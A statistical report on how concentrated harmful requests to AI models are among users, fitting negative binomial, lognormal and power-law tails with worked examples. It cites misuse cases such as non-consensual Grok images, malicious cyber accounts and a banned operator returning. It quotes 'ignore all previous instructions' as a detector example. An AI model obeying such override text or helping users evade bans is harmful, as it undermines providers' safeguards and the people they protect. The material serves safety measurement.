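# How concentrated is harmful use of AI models? Fitting power-law, negative binomial and lognormal tails to per-user counts from incomplete logs

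## What is being counted, and why does the shape of the tail matter?

The concentration of harmful use is the share of harmful requests to an AI model that comes from a small number of users. Companies that run chatbots and image generators log users' requests, some of which break the rules, such as requests for malware or for sexual images of a real person. Anyone with access to the logs can count each user's harmful requests, rank the users by that count, and calculate how much of the total comes from those at the top. Criminologists have long done this with offenders, and epidemiologists with infected people who pass on a disease. Most of the statistical tools come from those and related fields.

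The basic quantity is the per-user count X, the number of harmful requests one user makes in a stated period. Users who make none have X = 0 and belong in the data, although many logs leave them out.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides an example of real per-user counts. It sampled about two million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X, from five weeks of early 2026, and looked for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Of the 19,998 users who had asked Grok for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case, and 669 of those had exactly one. The nine most active users had 309 of the 1,526 cases, or 20.3%.

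### Four choices behind every count

X, the number of harmful requests a user makes in a given period, depends on how "harmful", "request" and "user" are defined and on the period chosen, so a different team could have gotten different numbers from the same conversations.

Measures of what is harmful can differ widely. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over the same 1.5 million user messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules. The other was the harassment and hate part of OpenAI's automatic content filter. The pattern list flagged 31,755 messages, and the filter flagged only 3,240 of the same ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was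 0.12. Much of the disagreement reflects what each detector looks for rather than how accurate it is. For example, "ignore all previous instructions" contains nothing toxic, and a polite request for a racist joke contains no hostility to the chatbot. Some misuse can't be detected from single messages. In the hacking operations that OpenAI (2025) disrupted, the activity generally consisted of "otherwise innocuous requests", and the company looks for patterns of behaviour across them.

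The second choice matters when a user sends the same message many times. In Zeng and colleagues' data, at least one detector flagged 4.96% of messages but 6.82% of conversations, and 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones. Counting a pasted template once rather than every time will change which users look extreme. The treatment of refusals also affects the counts. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which Grok produced the image, so a user whose twenty requests were all refused has a count of zero.

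OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) noted that the "user" may be a developer who builds an application or a person who uses it. One account can also serve many users, and one user can run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also describes a campaign to copy the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges in three months through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Counting by operator instead of by account would turn those thousands of heavy users into one user with a very large X. People who misuse AI may also work with several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so any one provider's count may be only part of a person's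 total.

The period matters because rare behaviour takes time to show. A user who averages one harmful request every ten weeks will appear in about one weekly log in ten, and in nearly every yearly one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share would probably be higher over a year. It also depends on whether users or messages are counted, as the corresponding share of messages was 0.01%. These are signs of illness, not harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies.

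### From equal users to extreme ones

Suppose that every user has the same underlying rate of harmful requests, λ per period, and that requests arrive independently. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability that a user makes exactly x requests is

P(X = x) = λ^x e^(−λ) / x!

If all users had the same underlying rate of harmful use, their counts would still differ by chance. The Poisson distribution describes this case, and its variance equals its mean. If the variance of real counts is clearly larger than their mean, the counts are overdispersed, and chance differences among identical users can't fully explain them.

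The Grok cases are far more concentrated than they would be if every user had the same underlying rate. The 19,998 users had 1,526 cases, a mean of about 0.076 each. If all users shared that rate, a Poisson distribution would give about 55 people with two or more cases and practically nobody with five. In the data, 170 people had two or more, and the top nine averaged 34.

The table below compares two invented populations. Each has 1,000 users and 1,000 harmful requests, so the mean is 1 request per user. Population A follows a Poisson distribution, with the number of users at each count rounded to the nearest whole number. Population B is overdispersed. The survival function, S(x), is the share of users with at least x harmful requests.

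| Count x | Users in A | S(x) in A | Users in B | S(x) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 100% | 802 | 100% |
| 1 | 368 | 63.2% | 100 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 184 | 26.4% | 40 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 61 | 8.0% | 20 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 15 | 1.9% | 10 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 8 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 5 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.1% |

The variance is about 1 in A and about 76 in B. The tail is the part of the distribution for users with very large counts (the bottom rows here), and it is very short in A.

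The averages are equal even though the heaviest user made 6 requests in A and 250 in B. An average fixes only the total number of requests, not how they are divided among users. B has 434 more users with zero requests than A, and these offset the high counts of the few users at the bottom of the table. Somebody who knew only the mean could not tell the two populations apart, and somebody who looked at a small sample of B might easily miss its heaviest user, who matters most.

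The top share summarizes the difference in one number. It is the fraction of all harmful requests made by a stated percentage of users, counting from the most active. The top 1% of users, ten people, made 4.5% of the requests in A and 55% in B.

A top share means little without its base. The nine heaviest users in the Grok study are about 1% of those with a confirmed case, but 0.045% of everyone who asked for an image. It also gives no idea of absolute size. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) traces 20.5% of toxic, manipulative or malicious items to 10 of 30,528 accounts, which looks almost the same as the Grok result. But those ten accounts averaged about 14,000 harmful items each, against 34 cases for the Grok nine. (The Moltbook items are posts by agents, not requests to a model.)

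### What turns on the tail

The top share helps show whether banning the heaviest users is worthwhile. Banning the ten heaviest users would remove more than half of the harmful use in population B but would make little difference in population A. The Grok data lie somewhere between, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that targeted restrictions could mitigate the abuse but not eliminate it. If X had banned every user in their sample immediately after a first confirmed case, and nobody had returned under another name, the bans would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The rest were first cases, which no rule based on a user's record can stop.

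That is still generous, since real bans come late and rest on guesses about who will continue the misuse. The best-known warning comes from policing, where Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, found that 10% of Chicago officers accounted for 70% of use-of-force complaints over five years. Among officers hired between 2000 and 2007, they then identified the 10% with the most complaints in their first 18 months and simulated replacing them with officers from the middle of the range. This reduced force complaints over the following ten years by only 6%.

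The gap arises partly because many officers with the worst early records did not have the worst later ones, and partly because replacements attract complaints too. Some of the original 70% was also chance, because there were far fewer complaints than officers. Unlike a police department, an AI company does not have to replace each user it bans, so in that respect the police result probably understates how much bans would help. But a banned user can open a new account. Anthropic banned the operator of one evasion platform in May 2026 and found the operator back within days. Some bans are also mistaken. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025, and about 1,700 overturned bans.

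A provider might use human reviewers or slower, more expensive automatic checks on some users instead of banning them. Whether it can afford this depends on how many accounts need it. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay about expensive safeguards, calculates that a measure that multiplies cost by 100 adds only about 10% to the total bill if it applies to 0.1% of actions. The same calculation works for accounts if they all carry equal traffic. The extra 10% would then pay for checks on the single heaviest user, covering 25% of harmful requests in B but only 0.6% in A. Heavy users probably send more requests of every kind, so the true bill would be higher. The essay acknowledges that the plan fails where risk is too widely spread, and A is a small example of that.

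The shape of the tail also affects how many requests to expect from the heaviest user as the population grows. Suppose a company studies 1,000 users but serves a million. If all users have equal rates, as in A, the largest expected count rises only from about 6 to about 9. In B, the increase depends on the tail beyond the last row of the table, and that row contains only one user, so there is almost no evidence about what lies beyond it. Suppose the share of users falls tenfold with every further 100 requests, which is an exponential tail. With a thousand times as many users, the largest expected count is three of these steps higher, or about 550 requests. If the share instead falls tenfold each time the count is multiplied by five, the tail is a power law, and three steps lead to about 31,000 requests. Both tails fit the table equally well. The choice between a power law, a negative binomial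 and a lognormal mixture therefore matters in practice, because the three can give nearly the same results for ordinary users but very different forecasts for extreme ones.

### Frequency and severity

The counts so far treat all harmful requests as equal, but some do more harm than others. Crime totals have the same problem. British police recorded 308,325 shop thefts and 551 murders in 2012/13, so shoplifting added about 560 times as much to the total as murder. In 2016, Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud proposed in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* that each offence be weighted by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines set as its starting point. Homicide starts at 15 years, which gives a score of 5,475 according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*. A user's total harm could be calculated the same way, by adding up the weights of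 that user's requests. The per-user count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

Weighting offences by harm can change who ranks at the top. Sherman and colleagues observe that prolific offenders tend to commit relatively minor offences, while very serious offenders may have few convictions. But weighting does not always make harm less concentrated. In the English county of Suffolk, 1.77% of the couples who came to police attention over domestic violence accounted for 80% of the weighted harm over six years.

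Some evidence suggests the same split exists among people who misuse AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and concluded that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). The group behind one espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. This is indirect evidence about X, because it counts techniques rather than requests. In a more direct example from Anthropic's 2026 threat report, one customer of the reseller relay took about an hour to have Claude draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The work was dual-use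 and Anthropic does not allege an intent to harm, but sorting users by volume would not find such a case. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and says that they "aren't typical misuse", so they cannot show how often this happens.

Counts do carry some information about severity. The Institute for Policy Research's *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, a summary of research on Chicago police, reports that the 5% of officers with the most civilian allegations were also much more likely to face lawsuits. How strongly counts and severity are correlated among AI users is an open question, and the answer may well differ between types of misuse, such as sexual images and malware.

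Severity also has its own tail. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which studies language models' mistakes rather than users' requests, found that equally accurate models differed about tenfold in expected catastrophic errors per million queries. Two groups of users with identical counts of harmful requests could likewise differ in how many of those requests are catastrophic. If severity has a heavier tail than the counts do, the most harmful user in a large log will usually rank first because of one extremely severe request, and may have a count of one.

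## What kinds of behaviour produce each distribution, and how do their tails differ?

The rival models all assume that users have different underlying rates of harmful requests, and that each user's count varies by chance around that user's rate λ, following a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, list these as the customary assumptions in research on accidents, where the models began.

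Averaging over all users gives a mixed Poisson distribution:

P(X = x) = ∫ [λ^x e^(−λ) / x!] f(λ) dλ

Here f(λ), the density of the rates, describes how common each rate is among users. The mean count, m, equals the mean rate. The variance of the counts is m plus the variance of the rates, so any difference between users' rates makes the counts overdispersed.

The models differ only in f. The upper end of f largely determines the tail of the counts, because chance changes a large count by only a small percentage. For example, a user with a rate of 1,000 will usually make between about 940 and 1,060 requests.

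### Gamma rates and the negative binomial

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, wanted to know whether some munitions workers were especially prone to accidents. They first tried a normal distribution of rates, but rates can't be negative and were probably skewed. They then chose what is now called the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

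λ^(k−1) e^(−kλ/m)

The dispersion k controls how unequal the users are. When k is large, their rates are nearly the same. When k is well below 1, most rates are close to zero and a few are high. Multiplying this density by the Poisson probability gives another expression of the same form, λ^(x+k−1) e^(−λ(1+k/m)), so the integral has an exact answer, the negative binomial:

P(X = x) = [Γ(k + x) / (Γ(k) x!)] × [k/(k + m)]^k × [m/(k + m)]^x

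Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The variance is m + m²/k. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the number of people each patient infects (Zhao, Chong and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease*).

Greenwood and Yule's data included accidents over five weeks among 648 women who made six-inch shells:

| Accidents | Women | Poisson | Negative binomial |
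|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The negative binomial fits much better, with k close to 1. But no woman had more than five accidents, so the table can't test a tail that runs to hundreds. Greenwood and Yule also admitted that "considerations of practical convenience" dictated their choice of curve. Infinitely many other skewed curves would have met their conditions, and they had no objective evidence for choosing among them.

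For large x, the first factor in the formula behaves like x^(k−1) and the last one is an exponential, so

P(X = x) is roughly proportional to x^(k−1) e^(−x/s), where s = 1/ln(1 + k/m)

The scale s is the count at which the exponential begins to dominate. Well below s, the probabilities fall like a power of x, and well above it they fall exponentially. *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1990 result by Willmot that gives essentially the same form whenever the upper tail of the rates resembles that of a gamma distribution.

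If k is much smaller than m, s is close to m/k. For example, with a mean of 1 and k = 0.001, s is about 1,000 requests. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the probabilities then form an almost straight line from 1 request to about 100, as they would under a power law. The slope is about k − 1 − x/s. It starts near −1 and reaches −2 around x = s, so someone whose data include few users beyond s could easily mistake the curve for a power law.

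The early slope offers a clue for telling a power law from a negative binomial. A power law that continues forever needs α above 1, or its probabilities would add up to infinity, whereas the negative binomial starts with an exponent of 1 − k, which is below 1. Some related models can start more steeply. *Upscaling human activity data* (2019) drops the zeros and lets the parameter corresponding to k fall between −1 and 0, which gives a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, followed by an exponential cutoff. A negative k makes no sense for gamma rates, but the formula still works without the zeros, and the paper reports that the resulting distribution describes human activity well.

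### Pareto rates and the power law

Suppose instead that the rates follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of users with a rate above λ is (λ₀/λ)^a for every λ above some minimum λ₀. The density is

f(λ) = a λ₀^a / λ^(a+1)

The tail of the counts then has the same exponent as the tail of the rates. For large x, S(x) is close to (λ₀/x)^a, and P(X = x) falls as x^(−α), with α = a + 1. Valiquette and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the upper tail of the rates follows a power law, whatever the rest of their distribution looks like. The extreme value index ξ, which this report uses to measure how heavy a tail is, equals 1/a here and zero for the negative binomial and lognormal models.

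The mean of a power law is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2.

Researchers often skip the rates and apply a power law directly to the positive counts:

P(X = x, given X ≥ 1) = x^(−α) / ζ(α)

Dividing by the zeta function ζ(α), which is the sum 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bogachev, Nuermaimaiti and Voss (2023), in *Limit Shape of the Generalized Inverse Gaussian-Poisson Distribution*, trace this form to Lotka's work on how many papers chemists and physicists publish. They add that it often fits well over only part of the range. The model they study has a different distribution of rates. Its tail is a power multiplied by an exponential, like the negative binomial's, but the exponent of the power can take a wider range of values.

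The mean and variance aren't enough to choose between these tails. An insurance paper, *About the Justification of Experience Rating* (2010), compares gamma-distributed claim rates, which produce a negative binomial, with inverse-gamma rates, which have a power-law upper end. Both models have a mean of 0.001 claims and a variance 1.01 times the mean. On logarithmic axes the inverse-gamma model is a straight line, while the negative binomial drops very fast. The negative binomial's dispersion here is k = 0.1, which means that, far into the tail, customers with one more claim are about 100 times rarer.

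### Lognormal rates and groups of users

A lognormal distribution is a natural choice if a user's rate is the product of many factors, such as free time, motivation and skill at getting around refusals. The logarithm of the rate is then a sum of many terms, which tends towards a normal distribution. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the Poisson-lognormal is

P(X = x) = (1/x!) ∫ λ^x e^(−λ) × [1/(λσ√(2π))] exp(−(ln λ − μ)²/(2σ²)) dλ

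The integral has no closed form, so software calculates it numerically. The mean is m = e^(μ + σ²/2). For large x, S(x) is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (ln x − μ)/σ.

A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential. Its slope on logarithmic axes is about −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², so it steepens by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in x. The curve bends visibly at σ = 1, but at σ = 4 the slope changes by only 0.14 per tenfold increase, and the curve looks almost straight across a thousandfold range.

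Valiquette, Mortier and colleagues (2022), in *Choice of mixture Poisson models based on Extreme value theory*, compare the tails by the share of users with at least x requests who make at least one more. As x grows, this share approaches 1 if users' rates follow a power law or lognormal, m/(k + m) if they follow a gamma distribution with shape k and mean m, and zero if all users have the same rate. When k is small compared with m, the gamma limit is also close to 1, which they note can make the negative binomial hard to distinguish from the lognormal.

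A lognormal mixture divides users into groups, each with its own μ and σ. The overall probability is a weighted average:

P(X = x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

where w₁ is the share of users in the first group and P₁ is that group's Poisson-lognormal. The extreme tail can come entirely from a tiny group. Suppose that 99.9% of users have a median rate of 0.001 requests a month with σ = 1.5, and the remaining 0.1% have a median rate of 10 with σ = 1. Among 100 million users, about 1,100 would make 100 requests or more, practically all of them from the small group. A sample of 1,000 users would contain only one member of that group on average, which isn't enough to estimate its μ, let alone its σ.

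Tails heavier than a power law are also possible. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026) describes a generalization of the Poisson-lognormal in which the logarithm of the rate follows a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one. S(x) then falls as a power of ln x, and the mean is infinite. This may suit a model designed to handle a few extreme outliers, but it seems unrealistic as a forecast of how many requests people will make.

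In practice, rates have a ceiling, because a provider can limit how fast an account sends requests. Valiquette and colleagues show that the far tail then falls like that of a Poisson distribution whose mean is the highest possible rate. A power law can therefore describe real users only up to some count, and bans may lower that count. It may be impossible to tell from the data where the power law ends. For Lotka's counts of papers per author, *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (2015) compares a pure power law with one that has a cutoff parameter of one millionth. The two are virtually indistinguishable over the observed range of 1 to 346 papers, although the second must eventually fall exponentially.

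### An example with 100 million users

Suppose a provider has 100 million users who make an average of m = 0.02 harmful requests each in a month, and 0.304% of them (304,000 people) make at least one. The mean and this share determine both parameters of the negative binomial, m and k. The share of users with no harmful requests is (1 + m/k)^(−k). When k = 0.001, this is 21^(−0.001) = 0.99696, which leaves 0.304% with at least one.

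The scale s is 1/ln(1.05), or about 20.5 requests. A count of 1,000 is nearly 49 times that, and e^(−49) is less than one in a billion trillion. The expected number of users with 1,000 requests or more is about 10^(−18), which is effectively zero.

The power law covers only positive counts, so its mean must match the average among users with at least one request, which is 0.02/0.00304, or 6.58. The model's mean is ζ(α − 1)/ζ(α), which equals 6.58 when α is about 2.1035. Of the 304,000 users with any requests, 0.0285%, or about 87 people, would then have 1,000 or more.

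The Poisson-lognormal matches the same two figures when σ = 4.24 and μ = −12.9. The table shows the expected number of users at or above each count.

| Requests | Negative binomial | Poisson-lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 304,000 | 304,000 | 304,000 |
| 10 or more | 60,700 | 18,300 | 14,700 |
| 100 or more | 137 | 1,840 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 150 | 87 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 9 | 7 |
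| 100,000 or more | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The negative binomial has about four times as many users with 10 or more requests as the power law. It has almost no extreme users, so moderately active users have to make up the same total. A provider looking only at this row might well think the negative binomial was the more worrying model.

The lognormal model predicts more users at 1,000 requests than the power law does, even though its tail is lighter in theory. The two curves have almost the same slope there, about −2.10. The power law overtakes the lognormal only at around 40,000 requests, where both models predict one or two users. For this provider, choosing between a lognormal and a power law would matter much less than ruling out the negative binomial.

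With complete logs, the negative binomial and the power law should be easy to tell apart, because the negative binomial implies about 95,000 users with exactly one request and the power law implies about 195,000. Confusing them is a serious risk when only summary figures are available, or when a small sample contains few positive counts. In simulations with 250 counts per sample, Valiquette and colleagues found that their selection method wrongly preferred lognormal rates in 22–23% of the samples generated from gamma rates.

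About 23% of the power law's mean comes from users with more than a million requests each, but a population of 100 million would contain only 0.04 such users on average. Most months would have none, and the measured mean in those months would usually be below 0.02. Matching a heavy-tailed model to an observed average can therefore give the wrong exponent, which is one reason to estimate the parameters from the full set of counts.

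### Users who would never make a harmful request

The power law in the example needed a separate figure for the share of users with no requests. That makes it a hurdle model. A user first either crosses the hurdle, with probability h, or makes no harmful requests. Those who cross it have counts of at least 1:

P(X = 0) = 1 − h

P(X = x) = h × Q(x) / (1 − Q(0)) for x ≥ 1

Q can be any count distribution, such as a negative binomial. Dividing by 1 − Q(0) removes its zeros.

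A zero-inflated model instead assumes that a share π of users would never make such a request, while everyone else has counts that follow Q, which may also be zero:

P(X = 0) = π + (1 − π)Q(0)

P(X = x) = (1 − π)Q(x) for x ≥ 1

The hurdle model treats all users with a count of zero as one group, while the zero-inflated model divides them into those who would never misuse the system and those who might but happened not to that month. Hilton and Hall explain in *A beta-Poisson model for infectious disease transmission* that, in epidemiology, the extra zeros can represent patients who infect nobody because they are in hospital or too ill to meet people.

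Neither version changes the shape of the tail for a given Q, because each multiplies the probability of every positive count by a constant. But allowing for extra zeros can change the estimate of k, which does affect the tail. In the 100-million-user example, suppose only 0.36% of users would ever make a harmful request, and their counts follow a negative binomial with k = 1 and a mean of 5.58. This gives the same overall mean of 0.02 and the same 304,000 users with any requests, but the expected number of users with 100 or more requests is 0.02, compared with 137 in the ordinary negative binomial. A provider that knew only the overall mean and the number of users with any requests could not choose between the two models.

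A very small k has much the same effect as zero inflation. With k = 0.001 and a mean of 0.02, half of all users have a rate below about 10^(−300) requests a month, which is effectively never. Zhao and colleagues criticize the use of the negative binomial in epidemiology because it implies that some patients have almost no chance of infecting anyone. They add a constant rate shared by all patients, which gives the Delaporte distribution and leaves the exponential decline of the tail unchanged. Near-zero rates seem less of a problem for harmful requests, because many people would never ask for malware.

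A zero-inflated Poisson model separates out the people who never misuse an AI model but gives everyone else the same rate, so its tail is as short as an ordinary Poisson tail and it can't account for extreme users. Hilton and Hall fitted it to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, in which one patient infected 40 others. It scored 579 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, against 357 for the negative binomial (lower is better). Even among the people who do transmit a disease or misuse an AI model, rates differ greatly.

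### The same distribution from different causes

Different kinds of behaviour can produce exactly the same negative binomial distribution, so a good fit does not show that users have stable, gamma-distributed rates. Greenwood and Yule considered the possibility that one accident changes the chance of the next, but the general formula they derived was too awkward to use much.

A simpler version assumes that all users start identical and that each harmful request raises the user's rate by a fixed amount, perhaps because success encourages them or because they learn which prompts work. If the rate is b + cx after x requests, the counts at time t follow a negative binomial with k = b/c and a mean of k(e^(ct) − 1). Reproducing the example with 100 million users would require every user to start at a rate of 0.00304 requests a month and each request to add 3.04 to that user's monthly rate.

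Occasional bursts of misuse can also produce the negative binomial. Suppose that all users have the same small chance of starting a session of misuse, with an average of 0.00304 sessions a month, and that the number of harmful requests per session follows a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 6.57, in which the probability of n requests is proportional to q^n/n. The monthly counts then again follow the negative binomial with k = 0.001 and a mean of 0.02.

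These explanations lead to very different expectations about a user who made ten requests this month:

| Cause | Expected requests next month |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between users | 9.5 |
| Each request raises the user's later rate | 200 |
| Random sessions, with identical users | 0.02 |

The figure of 200 holds only if the escalation continues unchecked, which is unlikely for long. Banning this user would prevent about nine or ten requests next month if differences between users are stable, and almost none if the sessions are random. If each request encourages more, stopping the early ones could matter most.

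Data from later months would help distinguish these explanations, and the timing of requests within a month might too. With stable rates, a user's requests are spread evenly over the month on average. With the escalation described above, they bunch towards the end, and with random sessions they come in clusters. But timing can't always distinguish escalation from stable rates. If the effect of past requests fades over time so that a user's rate is (k + x)/(k/m + t) after x requests and t months, the sequence of requests has exactly the same probabilities as under stable gamma-distributed rates. No log of ordinary behaviour, however detailed, could then separate the two. An experiment could, for example by blocking some users' first requests at random and checking whether those users make fewer later.

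Power laws are just as ambiguous. Stable differences between users produce one if they follow a Pareto distribution, but Bogachev and colleagues say the conventional explanation is cumulative advantage ("success breeds success"), which they note has critics.

Growth combined with random departures can also produce a power law. Suppose that each user's count grows as e^(ct) and that the remaining users quit at a constant rate θ. A user reaches x requests after a time of ln(x)/c, and the share who stay that long is e^(−θ ln(x)/c) = x^(−θ/c), which is a power law with a = θ/c. If counts doubled every week and 53% of the remaining users quit each week, a would be about 1.10, the value in the example. The heaviest users would be those who had stayed longest, and they would not need to have been unusual from the start.

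A user's rate may also depend on both how much the person uses AI and how inclined they are to misuse it. Irwin's generalized Waring distribution, developed for accidents in the 1960s, combines differences in exposure to risk with differences in proneness. It belongs to the power-law group in Valiquette and colleagues' classification. Swapping the exposure and proneness parameters leaves the formula unchanged, so one month's counts could not show which of the two varies more, however well the distribution fits. A log of each user's total requests, including harmless ones, would measure exposure directly.

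## How is a tail fitted to count data?

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, because P(X = x) = Cx^(−α) means ln P(X = x) = ln C − α ln x. The traditional way to estimate α, which goes back to Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century, is to plot the share of users at each count, fit a straight line and measure its slope. This is easy, but the estimate is often badly wrong. It is better to work directly from the counts and find the parameters that make them most probable.

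### Straight lines on log-log plots

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tried the traditional method on 10,000 simulated counts with a true α of 2.5 and estimated α as 1.5 from the slope.

Most of the error in the fitted line comes from the far end of the plot. In the earlier example with 100 million users, the power law predicts about 195,000 users with exactly one request and 0.1 users with exactly 1,000. Usually no user has exactly 1,000, and the plot has no point there because zero has no logarithm. If one user does, the point is ten times too high. The points that appear in the tail therefore lie mostly above the true line. An ordinary regression gives each of them as much weight as the point for 195,000 users, so the fitted line is too shallow.

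Plotting the survival function S(x) instead removes much of the visible noise. On the same simulated data, two versions of this method gave estimates of 2.37 and 2.57, much closer to the true value. But their standard errors were 0.02 and 0.006, so both estimates were off by more than six times the stated error. Each point on a survival plot includes everyone counted in the points to its right, so neighbouring errors are correlated, but the usual standard-error formula assumes they are uncorrelated. A high r² doesn't establish that the tail is a power law either, because a lognormal can also follow a straight line closely over several powers of ten.

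Milojević (2010), in *Power-law Distributions in Information Science*, defends a different repair, logarithmic binning. It groups large counts into ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale, with ten ranges per factor of ten, and plots the average number of people per count in each range. The average includes counts that nobody has, which removes the upward bias. On simulated data with a true exponent of 2, the estimate was 1.31 from a line through the raw points, 2.10 from a line through the binned points, and 2.01 from maximum likelihood.

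Clauset and colleagues had much less success with binning. Their logarithmic bins again gave an exponent of 1.5 when the true value was 2.5, perhaps because they used up to 500 bins, and very narrow bins leave most of the noise in place. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2014), Virkar and Clauset tested bins that double in width and found only a modest bias, though maximum likelihood was still more accurate. Their version of maximum likelihood needs only the number of observations in each bin, so it would suit data from a provider that publishes how many users made 10–19 or 20–39 requests instead of each user's exact count.

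Milojević's better argument is that binning shows when a single power law is the wrong model. In one simulation the exponent changed from 2 to 1.1 at a count of 50, and the change was visible in the binned data but not in the raw points. A single line fitted to the bins gave an exponent of 1.49 and maximum likelihood gave 1.84, neither of which describes the tail. Binning is therefore useful for inspecting the data before fitting, but the estimate should come from maximum likelihood, applied only where the model holds.

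### Maximum likelihood for a power law

Suppose that the power law holds only for counts of at least u, the threshold. Among the users who reach it,

P(X = x, given X ≥ u) = x^(−α) / ζ(α, u)

where the sum u^(−α) + (u + 1)^(−α) + (u + 2)^(−α) + … is the Hurwitz zeta function, ζ(α, u). With u = 1 it is the ordinary zeta function from the previous section. If n users reach the threshold, the logarithm of the probability of all their counts together is

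ℓ(α) = −n ln ζ(α, u) − α Σ ln xᵢ

A larger α makes the zeta function smaller, which raises the first term, but it also makes large counts less probable, which lowers the second. The estimate α̂ is the value at which the two effects balance. No simple formula gives it exactly, so a computer searches for it.

The threshold is usually unknown as well. Clauset and colleagues choose it as follows:

1. Take each count that occurs in the data as a candidate for u, and set aside all users below it.
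2. Find α̂ for the users who remain.
3. Calculate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D, which is the largest gap at any count between the share of these users who reach that count and the share that the fitted power law predicts, ζ(α̂, x)/ζ(α̂, u).
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest D.

If u is too low, the data include users whose counts don't follow the power law, which makes D large. If u is too high, few users remain, and random variation makes D larger.

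Maximum likelihood alone can't determine the threshold u. Raising u removes users from the calculation, and as Virkar and Clauset point out, the likelihood is always highest when almost no users are left.

An approximate formula allows the calculation by hand. It treats each count as a continuous number rounded to the nearest integer:

α̂ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln[xᵢ / (u − ½)]

The standard error is about (α̂ − 1)/√n. Clauset and colleagues found the approximation accurate to about 1% when u is at least 6.

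For example, suppose that 16 users made at least six harmful requests in a month, with counts of 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 21, 30, 48 and 120. With u = 10, ten users remain, and the values of ln(x/9.5) are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.23, 0.39, 0.58, 0.79, 1.15, 1.62 and 2.54. They add up to 7.55, so

α̂ ≈ 1 + 10/7.55 = 2.32, with a standard error of 1.32/√10 = 0.42

The 95% interval for α runs from about 1.5 to 3.1. The mean would be infinite at the lower end, and even the variance would be finite at the upper end, so data from ten users give very little information about how heavy the tail is. But one extreme user does not dominate the estimate. If the heaviest user had made 1,200 requests instead of 120, α̂ would fall only to 2.01.

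Repeating the calculation for two other thresholds gives:

| Threshold u | Users left | α̂ | Standard error | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.32 | 0.42 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 7 | 2.17 | 0.44 | 0.098 |

The power law fits poorly from 6 upwards because it predicts 4.5 users with six or seven requests, and there are only two. The procedure would choose 10 from these three thresholds, but the fit is only slightly better there than at 12, and one more user could reverse the order. This procedure can fit a power law to any data, so separate tests are needed to check whether a power law is a good model.

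### Estimators from extreme-value theory

Statisticians who study floods and storms have their own methods for tails. The oldest common one, the Hill estimator, averages the logarithms of how far each large observation exceeds the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/n) Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Here ξ is again the extreme value index, 1/a. The Hill estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimate for a continuous power law, with α̂ = 1 + 1/ξ̂. It differs from the hand formula above only in leaving out the ½. It can't be used to detect a light tail, because the average of these logarithms is always positive.

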